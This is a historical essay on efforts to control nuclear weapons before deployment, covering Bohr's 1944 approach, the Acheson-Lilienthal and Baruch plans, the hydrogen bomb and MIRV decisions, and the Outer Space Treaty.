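In 1944 Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the Allied project, began to argue that Britain and the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. He expected other countries to master the technology eventually, and he saw international control as the only way to avoid an arms race. The Soviet Union would have good reason to be suspicious if it learned of the bomb only when it exploded, but an early approach might build trust while there was still no finished weapon to argue over. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr called for a full exchange of scientific information and a guarantee of common security, but did not work out how states would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants.

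Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Churchill rejected the idea and later described Bohr as "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for his contacts with Soviet citizens. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that Bohr made much impression on Roosevelt, and note that Roosevelt usually avoided disagreeing with people face to face. The documents support their view. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a private agreement that rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

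Ord argues that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan risked little because Soviet spies already had the secrets. Stalin already knew about the project, so he would have learned only that his allies were willing to tell him about it. It is impossible to say whether that would have changed his conduct. The Soviet project was still small, with about twenty scientists in 1943, so he had less to give up than he would have later. But he knew that his allies had been hiding the work from him, and one conversation might not have outweighed that.

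American officials had given the question little thought. Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told the scientists not to discuss it. But in September 1944 Bush and his deputy, James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, hoped for a time to trade atomic information for a more liberal government in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe think he completely misread what Soviet leaders wanted.

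In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, made the case again. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement would need. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. Four senior scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered several kinds of demonstration that month and concluded that none was likely to end the war. On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard full surrender terms and refused them, but the petition never reached him.

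The Chicago scientists predicted the arms race accurately. But they could not appeal to the public because the bomb was secret, and most of the officials who might have helped them did not know it existed.

### International ownership: the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Within months of Hiroshima, international control of atomic weapons went from a private worry of physicists to government policy. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no state could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The American government needed a plan to present to the commission.

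Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the job to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and led the drafting. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they don't.

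Their main reason was that producing nuclear power and building a bomb require largely the same steps. A state could legally mine uranium, refine it and run reactors, and only its intentions would distinguish it from a state preparing for war. Inspectors would have to follow every step and know as much as the people they were watching. A single plant for separating uranium-235 would require about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. The work would be dull, so it would attract few able people, and it would offend any country that hosted it. Each state would also still suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat.

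The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over all dangerous activities from states. They considered three activities dangerous: supplying the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and making weapons. The Authority's first task, according to the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, would be to own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. States and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and, under some supervision, operate certain power stations.

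Ownership made inspection far simpler. Under an ordinary ban, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to work out what the uranium was for. Under this plan, any mine the authority did not own was a violation, whatever its purpose. The plan could work only because a bomb needed uranium and few places had rich deposits of it. The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, to recognise new dangers. This was prudent, because even experts could misjudge what was coming. The consultants thought it impossible to maintain fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

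No world government existed to enforce this plan, so the consultants planned for the possibility that it would fail. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a clear advantage. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would see it happen and have time to respond with the plants on theirs.

Two parts of the plan were weak. The first was a technical safeguard. The consultants hoped to "denature" fuel for power stations by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel could not easily be used in a bomb. They admitted that a skilled state could undo this. Doubts grew so quickly that within two weeks of the plan's publication General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, called leading scientists together to assess the method, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).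 Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing never fulfilled the hopes placed in it.

The plan's other weakness was the order of events. The United States would release its knowledge in stages and transfer its plants over a number of years, but the plan set no date for the country to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues treated the sequence as a matter for negotiation that might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work. They also assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the arrangement collapsed at any point in the transition, and Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion.

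### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal, and gave him the power to change it. Baruch told the UN commission on 14 June 1946 that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept the international authority but reduced its role so that private companies could continue mining and refining. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original scheme had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

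Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban and destroy the weapons, then organise control under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | International authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages the most dangerous and licenses or inspects the rest | States keep them but may not make or use bombs |
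| First step | Authority takes control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban on atomic weapons |
| Violations | Visible early, so that others can respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws; veto remains |
| American bombs | Given up late, at no fixed date | Given up last | Destroyed within three months |

Neither government was likely to accept the order of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had bombs and was making more. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure the Soviet Union was not building its own. In July, while the talks continued, the American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

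The commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote amounted to a defeat. The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* follows the talks to 1949, when the first Soviet test, on 29 August, took away their remaining purpose. The test surprised most American intelligence officers. Groves had usually said that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years.

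### Why the plan failed

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war despite its veto. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the question had almost no strategic importance. The dispute still did some damage, because Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise. The Soviet government had reason to worry about a United Nations in which the United States and its friends had most of the votes.

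Secrecy did more harm, because Groves controlled the information everyone else relied on and could win an argument by implying that he knew something his opponents did not. His forecast that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's rich uranium ore. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough uranium and build a bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring turned opinion further against sharing anything.

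Still, better information might not have produced an agreement. A government that expected a Soviet bomb in four years might have negotiated harder or attacked first. Several American generals and writers urged preventive war in the late 1940s, and Zaidi and Dafoe think credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for it.

The order of the stages was a much deeper problem. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. A fairer order might have helped, but Congress would have had to accept it. When James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left the passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow in December 1945, Truman was annoyed and Byrnes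 had to put them back.

Even a fair schedule would not have solved the problem of inspection. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed wide access to Soviet territory. That access would also have shown American bomber crews where to find Soviet atomic plants, at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

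Historians generally believe that after August 1945 Stalin was determined to have a bomb and would not have accepted foreign inspectors. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given the project up. This alone would be enough to explain the failure, although the Soviet evidence is thinner than the American evidence and Gromyko was speaking forty years afterwards. American commitment was also doubtful. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, and by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

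Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes could have produced it. Stalin's intentions and the order of the plan's steps seem the strongest of these causes, and they were connected. Stalin distrusted the United States, which gave him good reason to reject a plan that would have left him exposed for years, and the plan did nothing to reduce that distrust.

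### What the bomb's existence changed

In 1939 only a few laboratories had to agree, and none had a weapon to give up. Early action should have these advantages, yet the attempt collapsed when one group refused. The physicists had no proof that a bomb was possible and could not check whether German scientists were holding back too. The approach of war also made agreement harder, so the failure is poor evidence of what scientists might have managed in a calmer decade.

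Within a year of Hiroshima, the American government had formally offered to hand over its most powerful weapon, on conditions, to an international body that would have more authority over states than the new United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the debate got so far. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought their country could not keep it for long.

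But the explosion that made control politically possible in Washington also gave the Soviet government a much stronger reason to build its own bomb. Until August 1945, a government that invested in a bomb risked spending a fortune on something that might not work. Afterwards it knew the money would produce a weapon, and the Soviet programme expanded at once.

In 1946 the bomb was hard to control because one state had it and its main rival did not, so any first step toward control looked dangerous to one of them. The Collingridge dilemma, which suggests that a technology becomes hard to control once much of society depends on it, does not explain this difficulty. No large arsenal or doctrine stood in the way. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year, so few that Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

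Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two powers might have reached a bargain more easily if they had been equally strong in both nuclear and conventional forces. Before the first test they were equal in nuclear forces, since neither had a bomb. That equality was gone by the time the United States was ready to negotiate, and it did not begin to return until the Soviet test of 1949.

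## The hydrogen bomb and the multiple-warhead missile: two chances to stop a weapon before deployment

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started a secret argument in Washington over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. It was then only an idea that might not work, and some of the government's scientific advisers opposed developing it. Twenty years later officials argued over whether to give up missiles with several warheads, which the United States had begun to test but had not yet deployed. Both times the United States went ahead, and within a few years the Soviet Union had the same weapon.

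### The advisers' report of October 1949

Lewis Strauss responded to the Soviet test by calling for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". He was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez also campaigned for the bomb, as did Senator Brien McMahon. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it.

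Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) described a design in which a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily, would almost certainly be needed to start the reaction. Nobody knew whether this would work, but the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. If the deuterium ignited, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more, because deuterium was cheap.

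The proposed bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing ones and devastate 20 to 100 times the area, since the area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy. The advisers thought that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets and that using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they urged the commission to study ways of producing more fissile material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

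All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate adequately with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped the United States could set an example.

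The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that the president denounce the weapon as wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Under their proposal, American restraint would have depended on the Soviet response. Fermi told a government hearing in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

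### Why a test ban needed no inspectors

Fermi and Rabi thought their pledge could work without an international control body, because other countries would very probably detect a test. The committee had explained that any country that wanted the weapon would have to test it at full scale, perhaps several times. The conditions inside the bomb were so extreme and unfamiliar that no calculation or smaller experiment could show whether a design would work.

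A large explosion in the open air throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, and the wind carries it across borders. Within a week of the Soviet test of 1949, an American weather aircraft had picked up debris from it over the Pacific. A hydrogen bomb would be far more powerful and so harder to hide. Unlike the Baruch Plan, a ban on thermonuclear tests could be verified using only aircraft and instruments outside Soviet territory.

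Such a ban is easiest to check before anyone has tested a hydrogen bomb. Until then, the absence of debris means that neither side has a bomb it can rely on. Once a country has tested a design successfully, it can build hundreds of copies without another explosion, so the absence of debris is no longer evidence about its arsenal. New tests are still as easy to detect, but banning them no longer keeps the weapon out of the stockpile.

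The danger of a ban was that either government could still do theoretical work, prepare a device in secret, and then break the agreement. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later compared the two countries' tests. He concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion, it would have had time to catch up, protected meanwhile by a much larger stock of fission bombs.

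Drafting the ban would have been harder than Fermi and Rabi's short statement suggests. The committee strongly supported work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient. Negotiators would have had to distinguish those from hydrogen bombs, perhaps by setting a limit on explosive force. The ban would also have preserved a large American lead, since the United States had about 300 fission bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union had about five.

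### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against building the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told Truman that it would be intolerable if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice: Dean Acheson, by now secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the commission. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded, and he said that left no choice.

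McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser in the 1960s, examined this decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, renouncing the bomb unilaterally or building it as fast as possible. Bundy found York's argument that waiting would have been safe technically persuasive, but he thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had tested first. He was troubled that nobody had offered Truman a third option, a proposal to Moscow that neither side test a thermonuclear weapon. Research could have continued while the two governments talked.

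Secrecy partly explains the omission. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. The General Advisory Committee agreed to keep its recommendations secret and did not lobby, while supporters of the Super lobbied hard. Bundy found no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea.

The failed Baruch Plan was also an obstacle. It was still official American policy, and Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any less binding scheme would provoke too much dispute to win approval before Truman decided. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had learned from the plan's rejection that seeming soft on inspection was politically dangerous. An arrangement that needed no inspectors could therefore look like a retreat, even though it avoided the demand that the Soviet government had found hardest to accept.

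### The proposal to postpone the first test

The design that the advisers considered in 1949 did not work. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable one, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. The United States scheduled a full-scale test, code-named Mike, for 1 November 1952 at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. The device was built to test the principle and weighed about 80 tons, far too much for any aircraft to carry. Planners expected to add usable weapons to the stockpile about 18 months after a successful test.

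In the spring of 1952, a State Department panel on disarmament began looking for a way to use the time left before the first hydrogen bomb test. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, Vannevar Bush was a member, and Bundy, who later wrote about the lost opportunity, was its secretary. In May the panel agreed to propose postponing the test to allow time to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would explode a hydrogen bomb.

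Bush took the idea to Acheson. Bush thought it improper to hold such a test days before a presidential election in which Truman was not standing, since the next president would have to deal with the consequences. He also saw that the first successful explosion would end the chance of keeping the weapon out of the world. Acheson would not try to stop a project with so much technical success and political support. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When others suggested, for unrelated reasons, waiting until after the election, Truman took this as a proposal to let politics interfere with national security.

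Mike exploded on schedule with a force of 10.4 megatons (10.4 million tons of TNT), nearly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Ivy MIKE leak* (Wellerstein, 2012) estimates that the explosion could have set fire to more than a thousand square miles, and notes that the American government tried to keep the test secret. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons that got some of its energy from fusion but could not be scaled up indefinitely. In November 1955 it tested a weapon of 1.6 megatons that worked on the same principle as Mike.

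### Whether Moscow would have agreed

Bundy complained that neither government ever raised a test ban with the other. He was careful not to say that Stalin would have accepted a ban, or that one would have lasted. The historian Barton Bernstein studied the 1952 proposal in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989) and also treated it as a possible missed opportunity.

Andrei Sakharov, the most important witness on the other side, helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his colleagues would have seen any American move to give up the weapon as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have kept developing their own either way. The Soviet record broadly supports him. Soviet physicists were studying thermonuclear weapons by 1946, and Sakharov joined a group working on them in 1948. In February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's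 announcement, the Soviet government ordered the development of two designs. The timing suggests that the announcement may have speeded up a programme that had clearly already begun.

This evidence counts heavily against the promise that Oppenheimer and the majority wanted the United States to make alone. Acheson could not see why the Soviet Union would follow an American example, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason why it would. The evidence counts less against a mutual test ban, which would have relied on detection rather than Stalin's good faith. Stalin might have refused a ban, since it would have left him far behind in fission bombs, or accepted it and prepared a test in secret. If York was right, neither outcome would have put the United States in serious danger.

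Going ahead also risked helping the Soviet Union, which supporters of the Super seldom considered. Soviet scientists would learn from a successful American test that a multi-megaton bomb was possible. The fallout might even have held clues to the design, though Soviet weapons scientists later denied having learned anything from it. York thought that without this stimulus the Soviet Union would probably have taken much longer to develop a weapon like the one it tested in 1955.

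Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. If the test had been postponed, the decision would have passed to Dwight Eisenhower and a new Soviet leadership. Nobody could have planned on that in 1952, and nobody can know what the new leaders would have done. The archives show fairly clearly that Washington passed up an attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb that would have put it at little disadvantage, but they give no good reason to think the attempt would probably have succeeded.

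### How one missile with several warheads rewards striking first

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile release several warheads and send each to a different target. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, describes two reasons for the programme. More warheads could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was expected to build, and they added firepower more cheaply than new missiles would.

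The trouble with MIRVs comes from the ratio of warheads to silos. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos. One attacks and aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying it. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the attack destroys, on average, 96% of the silos it targets.

| After the first strike | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
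|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker has fired | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos under attack | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 520 | 40 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 520 | 120 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 333 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 999 |

If two equally armed countries have single-warhead missiles, an attacker uses up its whole force and the victim still has more than half of its own. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker destroys nearly all of the victim's force and keeps a third of its own missiles in reserve. In a crisis, each country would then know that the other could gain by firing first, which would give it a reason to fire first itself.

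Real forces were less fragile than this because both countries also had submarines and bombers. A Soviet strike on American silos would not have prevented retaliation, but it could have destroyed a large part of the American force. In 1969, officials expected that the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, would be able to carry eight warheads by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s could then deliver 3,200 warheads, about three for each of the 1,054 land-based American missiles.

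### Flight tests before talks

In January 1967 experts at the State Department proposed a ban on testing any new type of strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs before their first flight. The Joint Chiefs objected that nobody could verify such a ban without inspectors on Soviet soil, although the evidence suggested that satellites could monitor it. To avoid a fight with the military, Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk left a MIRV ban out of the American plan for talks with Moscow. The plan allowed the United States to consider one if the Soviet Union suggested it.

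The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. Four days later Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks that were about to begin did not take place. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on the plan for the talks, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences. President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and needed most of the year to agree on a new position. By June the United States had flight-tested its Minuteman missile with MIRVs seven times and planned 21 more flights over the following year.

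Many people in Washington wanted to stop the tests. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium to the Soviet Union, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that this would limit his options. Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted both sides to "stop where we are", with no more missile launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. Kieninger reports that even members of Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's plan. The Joint Chiefs replied that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary, and Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviet delegation.

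John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, gave Congress a subtler argument for continuing in 1969. He said MIRVs were a hedge against Soviet defences and could become a subject for negotiation if those defences never appeared. According to the Stimson Center, he also said MIRVs would strengthen the American position in the talks. But each successful flight brought the weapon closer to deployment, giving the armed forces more reason to keep it and the Soviet Union more reason to want its own.

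### Two proposals that could not meet

In April 1970, just before the first full round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's nonbinding resolution urging both countries to immediately suspend the deployment of strategic weapons. That month the two delegations put forward their proposals on MIRVs.

| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | Inspectors on site |
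|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each proposal suited the country that made it. The United States had nearly finished testing, so a ban on flight tests would have hindered it little, and it could have kept making MIRVs and storing them. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a true MIRV and could not have developed one under that ban. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers catch up while the United States kept its new warheads off its missiles. But without inspectors, American officials could not have known whether the Soviet Union was obeying the ban on production.

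The White House blamed Moscow for the deadlock. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, states that the United States tried to negotiate limits and that the Soviet counterproposal in effect rejected them. Kieninger, working from American archives, concludes instead that Nixon and Kissinger designed an offer that would satisfy Congress but that the Soviet Union would refuse, and that they demanded on-site inspection for that reason.

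Kieninger's account fits the technical advice Nixon was getting. An outside advisory committee on arms control under John McCloy, a lawyer and former senior official, told Nixon in June 1970 that inspectors would add very little to American confidence in a MIRV ban. Kissinger's scientific advisers also thought that American intelligence could monitor one safely. But even without the demand for inspectors, the Soviet Union would still have had its main reason to refuse, which was that the United States had almost completed its tests and the Soviet Union had not begun.

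### Why checking became harder after the tests

Other countries can observe flight tests of MIRVs from a distance. A missile rises from a known test range, flies for thousands of kilometres and releases its warheads one after another, while radars and other instruments outside the country track them. When a missile is in its silo, its nose cone hides the warheads, and a satellite photograph cannot show whether there is one or three.

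Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a secret State Department memorandum written a month before the proposals, concluded that verification would have to rely on a ban on flight tests. A ban on deployment alone would require random inspections of the warheads on missiles already in place, which the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse. To close loopholes, the test ban would have to cover every kind of multiple warhead and "confidence" tests, the occasional firings that show whether existing missiles still work. Both sides could make monitoring easier by announcing launches in advance and using agreed test ranges.

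According to the same memorandum, American testing had gone far enough for the United States to deploy MIRVs with confidence without further tests. Spiers therefore warned that the Soviet Union might not accept a ban that prevented it from catching up, and called this a problem of negotiation, not verification. That was correct from the American side, because the United States could still watch for Soviet tests. But American tests were nearly over, so the Soviet Union could not learn which American missiles carried MIRVs by watching for more of them.

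The first Minuteman missiles with three warheads went into service in June 1970. McCloy's committee tried again that December, in a letter to Nixon that Kissinger (1970) answered politely but sceptically. It proposed that the United States pause deployment and the Soviet Union stop its flight tests while the two governments sought a permanent ban. The committee thought recent SS-9 tests looked like the start of a Soviet MIRV programme, and warned that the last chance to prevent one would soon pass. It added that the United States had never offered a flight-test ban without also demanding inspectors, so nobody knew how Soviet leaders would respond to such an offer. Kissinger doubted that they were serious, because their delegates had been "extremely coy" when Americans sounded them out.

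The committee underestimated how much time was left to ban flight tests before the Soviet Union began them. The Soviet Union first tested true MIRVs in 1973, but by then the American weapon was already in service.

### The Soviet MIRVs and Kissinger's regret

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. The second agreement froze the number of launchers but, according to the Department of Defense's official history, did not limit MIRVs or warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, but American officials counted about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

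In March 1973, according to Kieninger, Kissinger told the chief American negotiator that failing to limit Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem", and that matching them would not help because both sides would again have reason to strike first. In May he asked Brezhnev to accept a freeze that would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had. Brezhnev refused outright. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

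The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Because those missiles were larger than the American ones, they could carry more warheads, as officials had predicted in 1969. In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed that each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, a ceiling too high to solve the problem. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* gives Kissinger's later account that Soviet MIRVs threatened to put the American land-based force at risk by the early 1980s.

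In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like, and suggested that nobody had told him. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* points out that the Senate had told him, and the memoranda from Smith, McCloy and his own staff were even more specific. In 1983 Kissinger wrote that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog by arms control specialists, contrasts this with the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who thought the Americans had made little effort to discuss MIRVs because theirs were ready and the Soviet ones were not.

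### Whether a MIRV ban was possible

Kieninger calls the decision a self-defeating mistake, since Nixon and Kissinger wanted to restore American superiority but gave the Soviet Union a chance to overtake the United States. According to a more cautious verdict quoted by Krepon (2016), refusing to ban MIRVs was the key decision of the first SALT talks and harmed American security, but it is doubtful that Nixon and Kissinger could have made the Pentagon accept both a ban and tight limits on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to do the same.

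The American archives are strong evidence that the White House did not want a ban and never seriously offered one. Evidence about Soviet intentions is thinner. Soviet delegates did not raise MIRVs in the exploratory talks of late 1969, and in 1970 they asked for a ban that would have let them continue testing. That may have been an opening bid, or they may have wanted the weapon and been stalling. They were more clearly interested in limiting missile defences, and such limits would have weakened the main American argument for MIRVs.

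The best time to ban MIRVs was probably between January 1967, when the State Department proposed a ban, and the first American test in August 1968. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had flown one yet, so a ban on flight tests would have restricted both equally, and each could have checked compliance from outside the other's territory. But the Soviet Union still had fewer missiles and was reluctant to negotiate until it had caught up. By the time it was ready to talk, the Americans had started testing.

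South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* concludes from this history that MIRVs are nearly impossible to ban once they have been fully tested and deployed. The United States and Russia later limited the number of warheads on their missiles, but they needed inspectors at each other's bases to do so.

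## Treaties about weapons that nobody had yet

The talks on multiple warheads failed partly because the United States had almost finished its tests before the Soviet Union began. Governments did better when they acted earlier. In treaties of 1967 and 1971, they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the ocean floor, where nobody had yet put any. Both treaties dealt with a weapon that governments already understood. When negotiators tried to write rules for weapons that nobody could yet describe, they either quarrelled later over what the words meant or failed to agree at all.

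### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation it left in space disabled several satellites. But no state had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit.

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which gives the text and history of the Outer Space Treaty, describes several years of deadlock over a ban. The Soviet Union would not agree to restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. It dropped that condition after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told the United Nations that September that his government wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The United States replied that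 it did not intend to put any there.

Article IV of the 1967 treaty commits states "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The ban also covers other weapons of mass destruction, and it extends to the Moon and the rest of outer space. The American draft had dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the wider Soviet version, and neither country had to dismantle a weapon to comply.

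The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but a state may still design one, build it and keep it on the ground. The treaty also allows long-range missiles, which pass through space without entering orbit. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, the United States announced that the Soviet Union was testing a system that would put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed one orbit. American officials did not call this a violation, and the Soviet Union later put the system into service.

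The treaty lets states visit one another's installations on the Moon but gives them no right to inspect a satellite. The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* notes that the treaty has no compliance measures, only a duty to inform the UN, scientists and the public about activities in space. American officials had accepted this in 1963 because they thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, though tracking cannot show whether a satellite contains a bomb.

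### The Russian satellite

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. A burst of electromagnetic energy from such a bomb would immediately damage satellites within range, and the radiation left behind would wear out others. Mike Turner, a Republican congressman, warned that it could make low orbits unusable for up to a year (*Fortune*, 2025). *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) explains that Russian planners see the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. Satellites have also become more valuable targets since 1967. Ukrainian troops, for example, rely on Starlink's network of thousands of satellites.

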